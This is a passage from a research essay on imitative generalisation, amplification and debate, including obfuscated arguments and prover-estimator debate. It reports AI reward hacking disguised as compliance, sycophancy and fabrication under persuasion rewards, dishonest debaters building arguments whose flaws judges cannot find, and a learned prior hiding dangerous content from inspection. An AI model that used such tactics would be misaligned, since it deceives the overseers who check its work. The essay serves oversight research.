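The same discussion included an argument for the approach. Training a model against a tool for reading its thoughts can teach it to evade the tool. In this approach, the search improves the model only by writing better instructions, so it should favour accurate language. This is close to Christiano's own argument and has the same weakness. The search favours whatever text its immediate reader responds to, and people may understand that text differently.

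### Optimised text that nobody can read

Some prompts that work well on language models mean almost nothing to people. *Intriguing properties of language models*, a research group's web page, shows a jumble of Latin and Cyrillic fragments that leads a model to start listing problems with AI, just as the question "What are the risks of AI?" does. An algorithm found the jumble by searching for a string that would have the same effect as the question. The word "problem" is readable in the string, but nobody would recognise the string as the same question.

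These strings are not entirely random. *Evil twins are not that evil* examined machine-generated prompts for six language models of different sizes and families. The last token was often intelligible and strongly affected the output. A small but consistent share of the earlier tokens could be removed, and these were probably there only because the search had to produce a fixed number of tokens. These findings help explain how such prompts work, but they would not make one usable as a guidebook.

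Christiano's argument holds if a person reads every candidate, because a labeller given a jumble of characters would ignore it. But the search mostly uses networks that imitate people. A jumble would score well if it happened to make the likelihood imitator more accurate and the prior imitator report a high plausibility. Christiano accepted a version of this in reply to another commenter, Viktoria Malyasova. She asked whether an image classifier trained by his method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a network give the wrong answer. He said yes, because the classifier would copy the overseer's judgement, as existing classifiers already do, and would be vulnerable for the same reason.

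Retraining the imitators during the search corrects errors like the ones people have seen, but the search may then find others. Limiting what the search can propose is a better protection. In Christiano's plan, proposals come from a generator that imitates how people write instructions, and in GEPA they come from a language model that writes ordinary English. Biddulph and Carroll saw no completely uninterpretable prompts from GEPA, and did not expect any unless the rewriting model was trained specifically to write them.

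The evidence therefore suggests that the instructions stay readable mainly because of the model that writes them. When the scorer is a neural network, scoring alone does not keep them readable. Developers who train that model to earn higher scores, as Singhal and colleagues did with their prompt proposer, would therefore need to penalise it for departing from ordinary writing.

### Readable prompts that work for unstated reasons

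A prompt in plain English can still cause behaviour that it never mentions. Biddulph and Carroll found a few cases in which the sanitising model had removed the main description of a hack but left passages that indirectly led to the hack. Hacking became less frequent but did not stop.

Some hints in Hinted MMLU were fake programs that seemed to check the model's answer against a particular option. A prompt that called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy that option more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, a prompt that recommended words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of hacked answers, with no explanation, had the same effect. Biddulph and Carroll thought a careful person could probably notice such passages, since each search produces only one prompt.

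That would be harder if the instructions were as long as a library, or if the search had learned to avoid the passages that people object to. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* reports that, under realistic rules, reinforcement learning kept adapting after each exploit was closed, and the models learned to present their exploits in what the paper calls "the dialect of compliance". Repeatedly deleting suspicious passages from z and restarting the search could similarly leave passages that sound acceptable but still lead readers to the same answers.

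People also respond to more than the literal content of a text. If an editor deleted the snow rule from the guidebook but kept ten photographs of huskies in snow, labellers might still associate the breed with snow. The only sure way to find out is to test what people predict with the edited guidebook, ideally on photographs of huskies without snow and other dogs in snow.

### Instructions that are useful but false

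Labellers assume the guidebook is true when they make predictions, so a false statement in it can improve the score if it leads them to better answers.

In Targeted Sycophancy, the prompt falsely said that a trusting user's suspicion was "objectively true" and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced technology. A model that acted on this claim earned more reward. The fault lay in the reward, which favoured telling trusting users what they wanted to hear.

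False statements can win even with perfectly accurate labels, if they correct a habit of the reader. Suppose that 60% of the wolf-like dogs in D are huskies. Labellers tend to discount what they are told, so when the guidebook gives the true figure they answer 0.5, and when it falsely gives 80% they answer 0.6. The average score per photograph is the expected logarithm of the probability given to the right label:

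true figure: 0.6 log 0.5 + 0.4 log 0.5 = −0.693

false figure: 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4 = −0.673.

With these invented numbers, the false figure gains 0.020 on each photograph, or about 20 over a thousand photographs. That is enough to outweigh people's doubts even if they consider the true figure 500 million times more plausible.

The error does no harm while labellers keep discounting the figure in the same way. It becomes harmful when someone uses the guidebook for another purpose, such as estimating how many huskies there are, or when an AI assistant reads it and takes the 80% literally. The search could find a guidebook that contains the true figure and a warning not to discount it. The human prior would favour that guidebook if it led to the same predictions, but the search would have to find it first.

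False instructions of this kind would be hard to detect by testing predictions on D, since they were chosen because they improve those predictions. Developers could instead test the guidebook with different people, or with the same people under different conditions. A statement that is useful because it is true should help most readers, while one that is useful because it corrects a particular group's habits should mislead readers who don't share them.

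### Text selected for its effect on readers

The human prior gives higher scores to instructions that seem plausible, and good writing can make a false claim seem plausible. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour increased substantially when reinforcement learning rewarded language models only for how far they changed a reader's beliefs. This happened because the reward favoured whatever strategies changed beliefs most, acceptable or not. The models also made things up, partly through deception and partly through ordinary hallucination.

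Imitative generalisation rewards persuasion less. When labellers judge answers in D, they already assume that z is true, so a persuasive style adds nothing unless it also makes the text clearer. Persuasion affects only the judgement of z's plausibility. Making people 10,000 times more confident in a false guidebook would raise its score by 9.2. A guidebook that raised the average probability of the right label from 0.95 to 0.96 would gain the same amount over about 880 photographs.

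Persuasion matters most when competing instructions fit D about equally well, because the choice between them then depends on the human prior. A false account can be chosen over the true one if it is more persuasive, and the mistake may show only on D′.

Developers may be able to get instructions that are both honest and convincing. In the persuasion experiments, combining explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took alignment into account made even smaller models both more aligned and more persuasive. Developers could similarly train the model that writes z to avoid fabrication and to make its claims easy to check.

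Chantiel, another commenter on *Learning the prior*, raised the possibility of deliberate manipulation. If the learning process used in the search contained a reasoner with its own goals, as Christiano feared the poor priors of neural networks might allow, that reasoner would have an incentive to put something dangerous into the learned prior and make it look as safe as possible to any inspection tool. Chantiel thought this could be avoided only if the learner were too weak to do it or if people had interpretability tools good enough to verify that the learned prior was safe.

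The experiments with prompts cannot establish how likely this is. GEPA produced text that openly described hacking, but its objective did not reward concealment. A search whose objective rewarded deceiving readers could produce equally clear English that omitted important information.

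## How amplified overseers use instructions too long to read

A person labelling a photograph can't first read a million pages of instructions, z, even if every page is clear and true. In Christiano's full proposal, AI assistants do most of the reading. Barnes noted that this requires an aligned model with enough time and capacity to work through z and extract the relevant parts for a person.

### One question answered by amplification

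Suppose z is a guide to dogs with a million entries, and the question x is a photograph of a dog on grass. The overseer asks what z implies about the dog's breed. The guide is too long for anyone to read in full, so the overseer splits the question up. One assistant lists the features it detects in the photograph: a thick coat, upright ears, blue eyes and a tail curled over the back. Another searches z for breeds that fit the list and finds two, the husky and the malamute. A third looks for entries that distinguish them. In this invented guide, 30% of huskies and 1% of malamutes have blue eyes, while 20% of huskies and 60% of malamutes carry the tail over the back. The two breeds are equally common.

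The problem is now small enough for a person to work out. The eyes favour the husky by 30 to 1 and the tail favours the malamute by 3 to 1. If the two features are independent within each breed, the odds are 10 to 1 for the husky, and the overseer answers 0.91. The overseer has read a few lines of z and trusted the assistants' judgement that nothing else in it matters.

The assistants learn to do this in stages. In the method that OpenAI described in 2018, training starts with subtasks small enough for people to demonstrate and works up to larger ones. The smallest subtask might be comparing one entry with one photograph, and the next might be combining the results for ten entries under the same heading. After several rounds, the model can answer in one step a question that previously had to be split into many smaller ones. The method assumes that people can see how to divide each task into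 clear parts and can do the smallest parts themselves. That seems reasonable for looking up a breed, but less so for weighing a thousand weak clues.

Developers need these answers both during the search, for questions from D, and afterwards, for questions from D′.

### Finding one entry in a million

The assistants can find an entry quickly if z has a good index. Suppose developers arrange the million entries under ten headings, each divided into ten more, and so on for six levels. To find one entry, an assistant reads ten headings at each level, or 60 in all. Even a person could do this in five minutes, at five seconds a heading. Reading all the entries at a minute each would take a person more than eight years of full-time work.

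With b choices at each level, finding one of N entries means reading b × log_b N headings. If b is 10, making z ten times longer adds only ten headings to read, so finding an entry in a guide with a trillion entries would mean reading 120.

But the headings have to lead to the right entry. An assistant that chooses the right branch 99% of the time at each level reaches the right entry about 94% of the time. At 90% per level, this falls to 53%. A bad heading can also mislead every assistant. For example, an assistant trying to identify a healthy dog will probably not open "Disorders of the eye" to find the entry on blue eyes. A wrong turn at the first level leaves the assistant with 100,000 entries, all of them wrong. Overseers can reduce such errors by sending several assistants by different routes and comparing what they find.

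The index also helps much less when many entries matter at once. If a thousand scattered entries each change the odds slightly, finding them separately could require reading up to 60,000 headings. Summaries written in advance would not solve this, because which entries matter depends on the photograph. A trained assistant might estimate the combined effect in one step, but the overseer would then be trusting a network's estimate, which is close to what imitative generalisation is meant to avoid.

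A single entry in an unexpected place can also overturn the answer. Suppose the dog in the photograph wears a red collar, and an entry on the history of a kennel records that the kennel bred blue-eyed malamutes and sold them in red collars. None of the headings about eyes or tails leads to this entry. The overseer would have to search all of z to be sure that it contains no such exception.

### One question answered by debate

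Debate, which Barnes described on AXRP as closely related to amplification, gives an opponent a reason to find the exception. Christiano imagined two powerful models debating what to predict about x, assuming everything in z is true. They would cite small parts of z, and the human judge would need to understand almost nothing else in it.

In the dog example, one model argues for "husky" and cites the entry on blue eyes, while the other argues for "malamute" and cites the entry on tails. The first points out that the difference in eye colour is much larger, and the judge leans towards "husky". The second then cites the entry on the kennel and points to the red collar. The judge has read three short entries and can look up each one to confirm that it is in z. A model gains nothing by leaving out an entry that its opponent can find.

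*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives theoretical support for this. It predicts that the number of queries in a debate grows only logarithmically, like the number of headings in the index. However, the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the entry on the kennel. It is an open question whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power or for debates between language models.

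The judge also has to be able to follow the argument. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, compares debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one model. In its 2026 experiments with code, logic and mathematics, debate worked better than consultancy when the weak judge was above a certain level of capability. Labellers who cannot compare two percentages might therefore gain little from having two models cite z to them.

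### What z adds to amplification

If assistants can search a million-entry guide, they could perhaps search the training data D instead. One reader of Barnes's 2021 post suggested training an amplification or debate system on D′ and letting the people and models browse D as needed. The reader thought z might make this system more competitive but did not see how z would make it more aligned.

Barnes replied that capability and safety are hard to separate here, because overseers without z usually have to give up some of one to gain more of the other. When the reader also asked whether z would only save effort or would let amplification solve more problems with reasonable resources, Barnes chose the latter. She thought debate alone could answer the same questions only if the debate tree included subtrees the size of the whole training dataset at arbitrary points, which she said would take "a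 ridiculous amount of compute".

For example, suppose D has a billion examples and an argument depends on ten patterns in it. Checking all ten patterns without z could take ten billion judgements for a single question. With z, it would take ten searches of the index, which means reading 600 headings. Finding z takes a lot of work, but developers only have to do it once. If the search takes as much work as 10,000 passes through D, the work saved will match that after about 1,000 questions of this kind.

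These figures overstate the advantage when a sample would be enough. Assistants could look at 10,000 random images that contain a certain kind of curve and estimate how often the curve belongs to a book, to within about one percentage point. Sampling works badly for rare patterns, though. If one image in a million shows the pattern, a random sample of 10,000 will miss it 99% of the time. Sampling also requires somebody to know which pattern to look for, whereas the search for z is supposed to discover the patterns that matter.

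jon_crescent, a commenter on Christiano's original post, made a similar suggestion. If amplification can handle a z too large to read, it might handle D in the same way. They thought z was clearly better if it was much smaller than D, because developers would pay the cost of condensing the data only once. Otherwise they were not sure that either approach had a major advantage.

Christiano replied that, even setting aside the resources required, the assistants would still have to decide what to do with D. Their method would have to be at least as useful as ordinary training on D without introducing alignment problems of its own. He admitted that he had been vague about this and had assumed that a large enough system of people consulting assistants would reason well. jon_crescent found the reply compelling but not decisive.

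Imitative generalisation uses D to search for the instructions with the best combination of plausibility and fit. Assistants who only browsed D would need some other way to decide which patterns were real and how far to trust them.

### Whether the assistants must generalise

Imitative generalisation is meant to let people, rather than networks, generalise from D to D′. But the assistants are also networks, and jon_crescent objected that if they learn their work on D and then help with D′, overseers are again relying on a network to generalise under distribution shift.

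Suppose one assistant reports whether a dog's coat is fluffy. If it trained only on D, where all the huskies stand on snow, it may have learned to report a fluffy coat whenever much of the picture is white. It would then report a smooth coat for a husky on grass, and the overseer would give the wrong breed even if every entry in z is correct.

Christiano answered that developers should train separate assistant models for D and D′, or one model jointly on both, and never train the assistants on D and then run them on D′. They don't need recorded labels for D′, because the assistants learn from people's judgements. Someone who cannot name the breed of a dog on grass can still tell whether its coat is fluffy, and amplification can combine such judgements to answer larger questions.

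jon_crescent then asked why developers would need z at all if they were going to run amplification from scratch on D′, since amplification might outperform people without it. Christiano replied that the aim was to do as well as an ordinary, unaligned machine-learning system, which has learned from D. The overseers therefore have to learn from D as well.

His answer restores same-distribution training for the assistants only if that training covers the subquestions they will face as well as the photographs. New photographs may lead overseers to parts of z that they rarely used on D, so developers would have to keep collecting human judgements on the subquestions overseers ask.

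The two sets of assistants may also interpret z differently if they are trained separately. If one set calls a coat fluffy when the hair is three centimetres long and the other requires five, an entry that worked well on D will mislead overseers on D′. Joint training should make this less likely, and developers can test for it by giving both sets the same photographs.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

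Debate relies on the honest side being able to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on experiments with human debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. The researchers chose judges who reasoned well but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for them.

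Barnes and Christiano found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous claim and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers therefore let the opponent cross-examine a saved copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. In the human experiments, a teammate stood in for the copy.

However, they had no solution to what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error but was so large that neither debater could find it.

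They showed how to do this in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true and makes two claims, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The opponent knows that one of them must be false but not which. The debater then defends each claim by splitting it the same way, with a new statement each time. Every round doubles the number of claims, and exactly one is still false. After 20 rounds there are more than a million claims, and a judge who checks 60 at random has about one chance in 17,500 of finding the false one.

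Honest arguments can look much the same, because they may also have many steps that all need to be right, and a dishonest opponent can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano mapped out about 30 steps in each of two honest arguments, which covered less than half of each. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

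One commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to justify. For example, a physicist who has solved many similar problems may feel from experience that an approach will get messy. Barnes thought that debate probably works badly for such knowledge, which comes from patterns in data, and that imitative generalisation was an attempt to address this weakness.

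But if z is too long to read, imitative generalisation needs debate or amplification to use it, and the problem returns. In the dog example, suppose the model arguing for "husky" claims that no entry in z overrides the evidence from the blue eyes. It divides the million entries into ten branches and claims that none contains an exception. When its opponent challenges a branch, it divides that branch into ten more. The opponent may have learned in training that z as a whole points to "malamute" without being able to identify the entry responsible. If it has to guess at each of the six levels, it will reach the entry on the kennel in one debate in a million.

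Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography, to illustrate the problem. A quick test can show that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can choose some number X and claim that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't reliably say which without factoring RSA-2048. They did not expect this particular example to defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that the proof behind the test is much easier to check than the factoring claims.

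A computer could search a million stored entries for the words "blue-eyed malamute", but the problem is more serious if recognising an exception takes judgement, or if z has trillions of passages that a model produces only on request. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such lengths can arise because a computation may be short in a form that an AI system can judge but far too long to write out in a form that people can judge. Debaters would then have to use the short form as a guide and explore only part of the long one. With a large z, the short form might be a network's learned sense of what z implies, and the long form would be the passages and reasoning that support it.

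Amplification has a similar weakness. Barnes explained that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting the question into subquestions that the model cannot answer correctly. Without unpacking the entire tree of subquestions, the overseer cannot always tell the resulting wrong answer from a right one reached by a good split.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that overseers might be able to trust only arguments small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or arguments robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. For example, suppose a conclusion about a dog would change only if at least 10% of the relevant entries were wrong. If the conclusion was wrong, 60 random checks would find an error 99.8% of the time. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument. This was partly why Christiano moved away from the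 idea of a z much larger than a neural network.

### Prover-estimator debate

The honest debater in the million-entry example loses because it has to say which branch contains the exception. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules that remove this requirement. One model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to assign probabilities to them. The debate then proceeds as follows:

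1. The estimator gives a probability for the main claim.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out what it implies for the main claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction it predicted, and loses if the result differs in the other direction.
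5. The prover picks a subclaim to examine next, and the process repeats. At the lowest level, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose the prover claims that none of the ten branches of z contains an exception, when one of them does and neither model can tell which. The estimator can answer that exactly one branch contains an exception and that each is equally likely to be it, which gives each branch a 90% chance of being free of exceptions. If the prover picks a branch and says that 90% is too low, it is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1, but it is wrong one time in ten and loses 0.9. On average, the prover gains nothing from the obfuscated argument, even though the estimator never found the exception.

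Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot distinguish from the truth on average. The estimator needs moderately more computation than the prover if each claim has few subclaims. A dishonest prover therefore cannot gain from obfuscation. This part of the proof, called soundness, holds for bad arguments of any structure.

The other part, completeness, guarantees that an honest prover can win if it can answer every subclaim in its argument correctly and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. When ρ is small, the conclusion does not depend much on any few subclaims. In the paper's example, the claim is that a majority of studies of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter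 of the favourable studies would have to be overturned to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

The value of ρ strongly affects training. With d levels, the honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), and developers need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal. The table applies these formulas to a guide with six levels and ten branches at each, assuming every level has the same structure.

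| How the claim depends on its ten subclaims | ρ | Guaranteed average reward | Debates needed (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must be true | 10 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Most must be true, and seven are | 3.5 | about 1 in 6,400 | 1,800 |
| Most must be true, and all ten are | 2 | 1 in 128 | 64 |

"No entry in z overrides this rule" is a claim of the first kind, because an exception in any branch would make it false. For such claims, the new protocol needs about as many debates as a protocol in which the opponent picks branches at random. The claim that z contains an exception depends only on the entry that the prover cites, so its ρ is 1. Prover-estimator debate therefore suits questions that a particular passage or a large body of agreeing evidence can settle, but it is poorly suited to showing that nothing else in z matters.

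If the prover has only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments of this kind. They suggest that debaters might settle mathematical subclaims with proofs that a computer can check and leave less exact subclaims to prover-estimator debate.

The amount of computation needed also limits how z can be arranged. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. For q = 10, this factor is about a billion. A two-way index (q = 2) would reduce it to 64 but would need 20 levels to cover a million entries. The proof gives only an upper bound, so a trained estimator might be much smaller.

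The guarantees also apply to average performance over many questions, so the protocol can still reward the wrong side in a particular debate. They depend on the assumption that human judgements at the lowest level are correct. The researchers list systematic human errors as a problem for future work. In an online discussion of the paper, its proponents added that the prover and estimator should be similar models, because a much stronger prover might be able to hide flaws from the estimator. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem. The earlier version defined stability using conditional probabilities, and the new one uses the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong.

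Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Overseers could already stay safe by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. She had always seen the problem as distinguishing honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she did not think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the theoretical work by studying the same measure of stability, called fractional block sensitivity. It proposes a protocol described as instance-optimal, which usually means that a method does about as well on each problem as any method could.

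Experiments have given mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained language models on mathematics problems using rewards from a language model judge. When a single model was trained directly on these rewards, its scores from the judge kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training by debate reduced this damage from the judge's errors. This is evidence for debate in general, but the experiment did not test prover-estimator debate.

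Guan and Hou described their 2026 experiment in *When Debate Fails* as the first end-to-end test of the prover-estimator protocol. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They reported misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. Because the texts were long, this experiment resembles reading a large z more than the mathematics problems do, but the models were not using instructions selected by a search.

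## Judging the plausibility of a large body of instructions

An overseer who wants to label one photograph needs only a few entries from a million-entry guide to dogs, and an index or a debate can find them. Rating the guide is harder because the human prior measures how plausible z is as a whole, so every entry counts and no short list is enough. *notes on learning the prior* suggests that judging z's plausibility may be a much bigger problem than using z.

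On the most direct reading, the prior of z is the probability that every statement in it is true. If a model produces z on request, z includes every statement the model could produce. People can only think clearly about a few statements at a time, so any method of rating z must ultimately rely on people judging small pieces of it.

### Multiplying a thousand plausible statements

Suppose z has 1,000 statements and people give each a 99% chance of being true. If the statements are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If they are all rewordings of one claim, they are true or false together, and the chance is 0.99. One statement that is certainly false makes the probability of the whole zero.

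Every long z is improbable, but that matters little because the search only compares candidates. The larger problem is that the prior depends heavily on how the statements in z are connected. With a million statements that are each 99% likely to be true, the logarithm of the prior is −0.01 if they are either all true or all false, and about −10,050 if they are independent. To make up that difference with a better fit, the search would have to raise the log-probability of the right label by an average of 0.01 across a million photographs. A mistake about the connections could therefore outweigh almost everything the search learns from D.

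Judging how likely each statement is to be true doesn't determine the prior for the whole set. If each of 1,000 statements has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be anything from 1% to 100%, so the prior can be anything from 0% to 99%. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, trace the problem of finding this range to George Boole, who worked it out in the nineteenth century.

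Overseers who treated a guidebook's statements as independent would penalise repetition. If the guidebook described the husky's coat in ten slightly different ways, each with a probability of 0.9, its prior would be 0.35 when it should be about 0.9.

### From huskies to tomatoes

Geoffrey Irving's notes from January 2021, published as *Learning the smooth prior*, explain why it may not work to sort the statements into groups, such as huskies, malamutes and the care of coats, then judge each group separately and multiply the results. His example is a series of statements that begins with "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf." The next few mean almost the same, with small changes such as "big" for "large", and the series continues in small steps to "Tomatoes are usually red." Irving assumed that each statement has a probability of about 0.9. The husky statements are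 so closely related that any few of them are all true with a probability of about 0.9. Adding the tomato statement, which is almost unrelated to them, lowers this to 0.9², or about 0.8.

The steps between huskies and tomatoes are possible because, in a network that generates each sentence from a latent vector, one sentence's vector can be changed gradually into another's, with each sentence along the way closely resembling the next. The steps can be very small, so any statement may have a very large number of closely similar statements, and no point on the path clearly separates one group from the next.

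*notes on learning the prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which a network generated such paths. The sentences in between were almost always grammatical, and neighbouring ones often shared a topic and vocabulary. But one path went from "i can't do it" straight to "i can do it". If a model stated both a claim and its opposite as part of z, the prior would be zero. Irving wanted the model to attach probabilities to its statements, which could avoid this if the probabilities of the two claims added up to one. According to the notes, the number of grammatical sentences of a given length is limited, but even a few hundred similar sentences would be too many for a person to consider together.

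The calculation is sometimes possible even with many related statements. Suppose the path has 1,000 statements, and each depends on the others only through its immediate neighbours. If the first has a probability of 0.9, and each later one has a probability of 0.9999 when the one before it is true, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.81. People would only have to judge neighbouring pairs. Irving mentioned a similar case, the Wiener process, which describes a randomly wandering line. Once the line's position at one point is known, its path on one side of that point gives no further information about its path on the other. He hoped for something similar among statements, but they can vary in many more directions than points on a line, so it is unclear which few statements would separate the rest.

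The judgements would also have to be extremely precise. If people said 0.999 instead of 0.9999 for each pair, the result would fall from 0.81 to 0.33. Irving thought it was already hard to get well-calibrated probabilities from people for a single statement.

### Computing the whole from small groups

Irving hoped that some form of what he called the n-way assumption might still hold. It states that the probabilities of all groups of n statements, for some fixed n, are enough to compute the prior of z. He offered no way to do the computation and apologised for being vague. He noted that people already do something like this when they judge a complicated argument, because they try to base it on a small set of statements whose connections they can think through.

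Taken literally, the assumption is false. *notes on learning the prior* shows this with a four-sided die, and a slightly stricter version of its example also keeps the single probabilities the same:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Three events | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |
| Probability of each event | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of any two together | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability of all three together | 1/4 | 0 |

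In the first case, all three events happen when the die shows 1. In the second, the three never happen together. A person who knew only the probabilities of single events and pairs could not tell the two cases apart.

Judging statements in larger groups can still miss contradictions. Suppose a guidebook lists huskies as heavier than malamutes, malamutes as heavier than Samoyeds, and Samoyeds as heavier than huskies. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three. The same can happen with 1,000 breeds, if each is listed as heavier than the next and the last as heavier than the first. Any 999 of those statements are consistent, so someone who checked every group of 999 would find no contradiction.

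Even when the probabilities of pairs do limit the answer, the limits may be hard to find. Kaski and colleagues proved that finding the narrowest possible range for the chance that at least one of a set of events occurs is NP-hard, even when the probabilities of all the relevant single events and pairs are correct. This means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Earlier researchers showed that checking whether a set of claimed pair probabilities is consistent is also NP-hard. Developers who collected judgements on all 499,500 pairs in a guidebook of 1,000 statements might therefore be unable to tell whether those judgements contradicted each other. *Approximate Counting in Local Lemma Regimes* (2025) notes that computing the probability that all of a set of events occur is #P-hard in general, or at least as hard as counting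 the solutions to any puzzle in a large class.

These are worst-case results, and AI assistants could help with some of the cases. If the pair probabilities are consistent, a debater can prove it by listing possible states of the world with a weight for each. For 1,000 statements and all their pairs, about half a million states are always enough, and a computer could check the list. But proving consistency does not establish the prior. In the die example, two lists match every pair probability, but one gives a probability of 1/4 that all three events happen together and the other gives 0.

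Small groups are enough under some conditions. Barvinok (2025), in *Computing the probability of intersection*, proved that the probability of avoiding n bad events can be recovered from groups of events whose size grows only with the logarithm of n. Here a bad event would be a statement in z being false. The proof requires each event to be very unlikely and to share underlying facts with only a few others. For example, if each statement rests on two underlying facts and shares facts with five other statements, its chance of being false has to be below about one in 11 million. Barvinok thought this requirement was probably stricter than necessary, but 1% is far above the limit. Irving's path from huskies to tomatoes also breaks the other condition, because each statement shares facts with far more than a few others.

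Barvinok also describes a result from Linial and Nisan, who assumed nothing about how events depend on each other. To get a good estimate of the chance that at least one of n events occurs, they needed the probabilities of groups of around √n events. For a million statements, people would have to judge about a thousand at a time.

Overseers might settle for an estimate instead. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which Christiano co-wrote, describes a method that tracks how some groups of quantities vary together and treats every other connection as zero. If the method tracks single events and pairs on the four-sided die, it gives a probability of 1/8 that all three events happen, halfway between the two true answers. That is a reasonable guess if nobody chose the case. But imitative generalisation chooses z by searching for high scores, so it will tend to find instructions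 whose statements fit together worse than the estimate implies.

### How a debate about plausibility might go

A dishonest debater could use the second die case to defend an impossible set of instructions, by pointing out that any two of the statements have a 1/4 probability of being true together and presenting this as evidence that all three might be true. Irving described a related trick, which he called "lying with statistics". To make good instructions look implausible, a debater can choose statements that seem independent but are not, such as ten descriptions of the same coat, and multiply their probabilities together.

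In the discussion published with Irving's notes, Rohin Shah, who founded the Alignment Newsletter, asked why ordinary debate could not handle this. In his example, one debater claims that z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, with 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other claims that the total is 10⁻²⁴, because the second half has a probability of 10⁻¹¹ given the first. They keep halving the part they disagree about until they reach a single statement, such as "a husky is a type of dog", which takes about 20 rounds if z contains a million statements. One debater then argues that the statement has a probability of 0.99 on its own and that nothing else in z materially changes this.

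Irving objected that the person in this debate only sees one or two statements at the end, so the protocol seems to assume that pairs of statements are enough. Shah replied that the last step would need further debate, in which the debaters could quote from the rest of z as a large document. He thought that if this was impossible, ordinary debates on ordinary questions should be too. Irving disagreed, because people may be able to check debates about some questions but not others. Neither of them knew what the transcripts would look like. Irving had thought about it for longer, and he took his failure to find a workable format as evidence that there might not be one, or at least that finding one would take work.

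The last step is a claim that nothing in a million entries matters, and claims of this kind make debate vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Halving also works best when the debaters disagree about one passage. In Shah's example, the debaters' totals differ by a factor of a million. If they spread this difference evenly over a million statements, they would disagree about each one by only about one part in 72,000, and no judge could decide who was right about any of them.

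Some contradictions among many statements have a short refutation. In the example of the 1,000 breeds, an honest debater can summarise the first 500 statements as "the first breed is heavier than the 501st" and the other 500 as "the 501st is heavier than the first". The two summaries plainly contradict each other, and the debater can defend each one by splitting its statements in half and summarising again. *notes on learning the prior* suggests two ways to make debates about z safe. Developers could prevent debaters from using the n-way assumption where they know it fails, or establish that every misuse of it has a fairly simple counterargument. The notes propose classifying the patterns of dependence that break the assumption, to find out which have such a counterargument.

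Shah worried that a sufficiently capable model would eventually find a deceptive argument that exploits the gap between the assumption and the truth. He saw three possible answers: there might be no such arguments, a slightly wrong prior might do no harm, or developers could increase n as models became more capable. Irving favoured a weaker form of the first answer, though he also thought imitative generalisation might not work. He compared the problem to rounding errors in computer arithmetic. Engineers can design some calculations so that rounding errors stay within a known limit for every input, so even a highly intelligent adversary could not find an input that exceeds it. To do the same here, researchers would need to understand how the n-way assumption fails and how much safety margin to add.

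Irving returned to the subject in a comment on *notes on learning the prior*. He could not see how tools could communicate a model's statistical knowledge to people without some simplifying assumption. Safety would then require either that the errors from this assumption be smaller than the available safety margins, or that researchers find a way to elicit a model's knowledge and then restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

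### Whether cross-examination could replace the prior

Irving's notes began with the claims that people would struggle to assign a probability to many similar statements together, and that the best version of imitative generalisation might be a form of debate with cross-examination.

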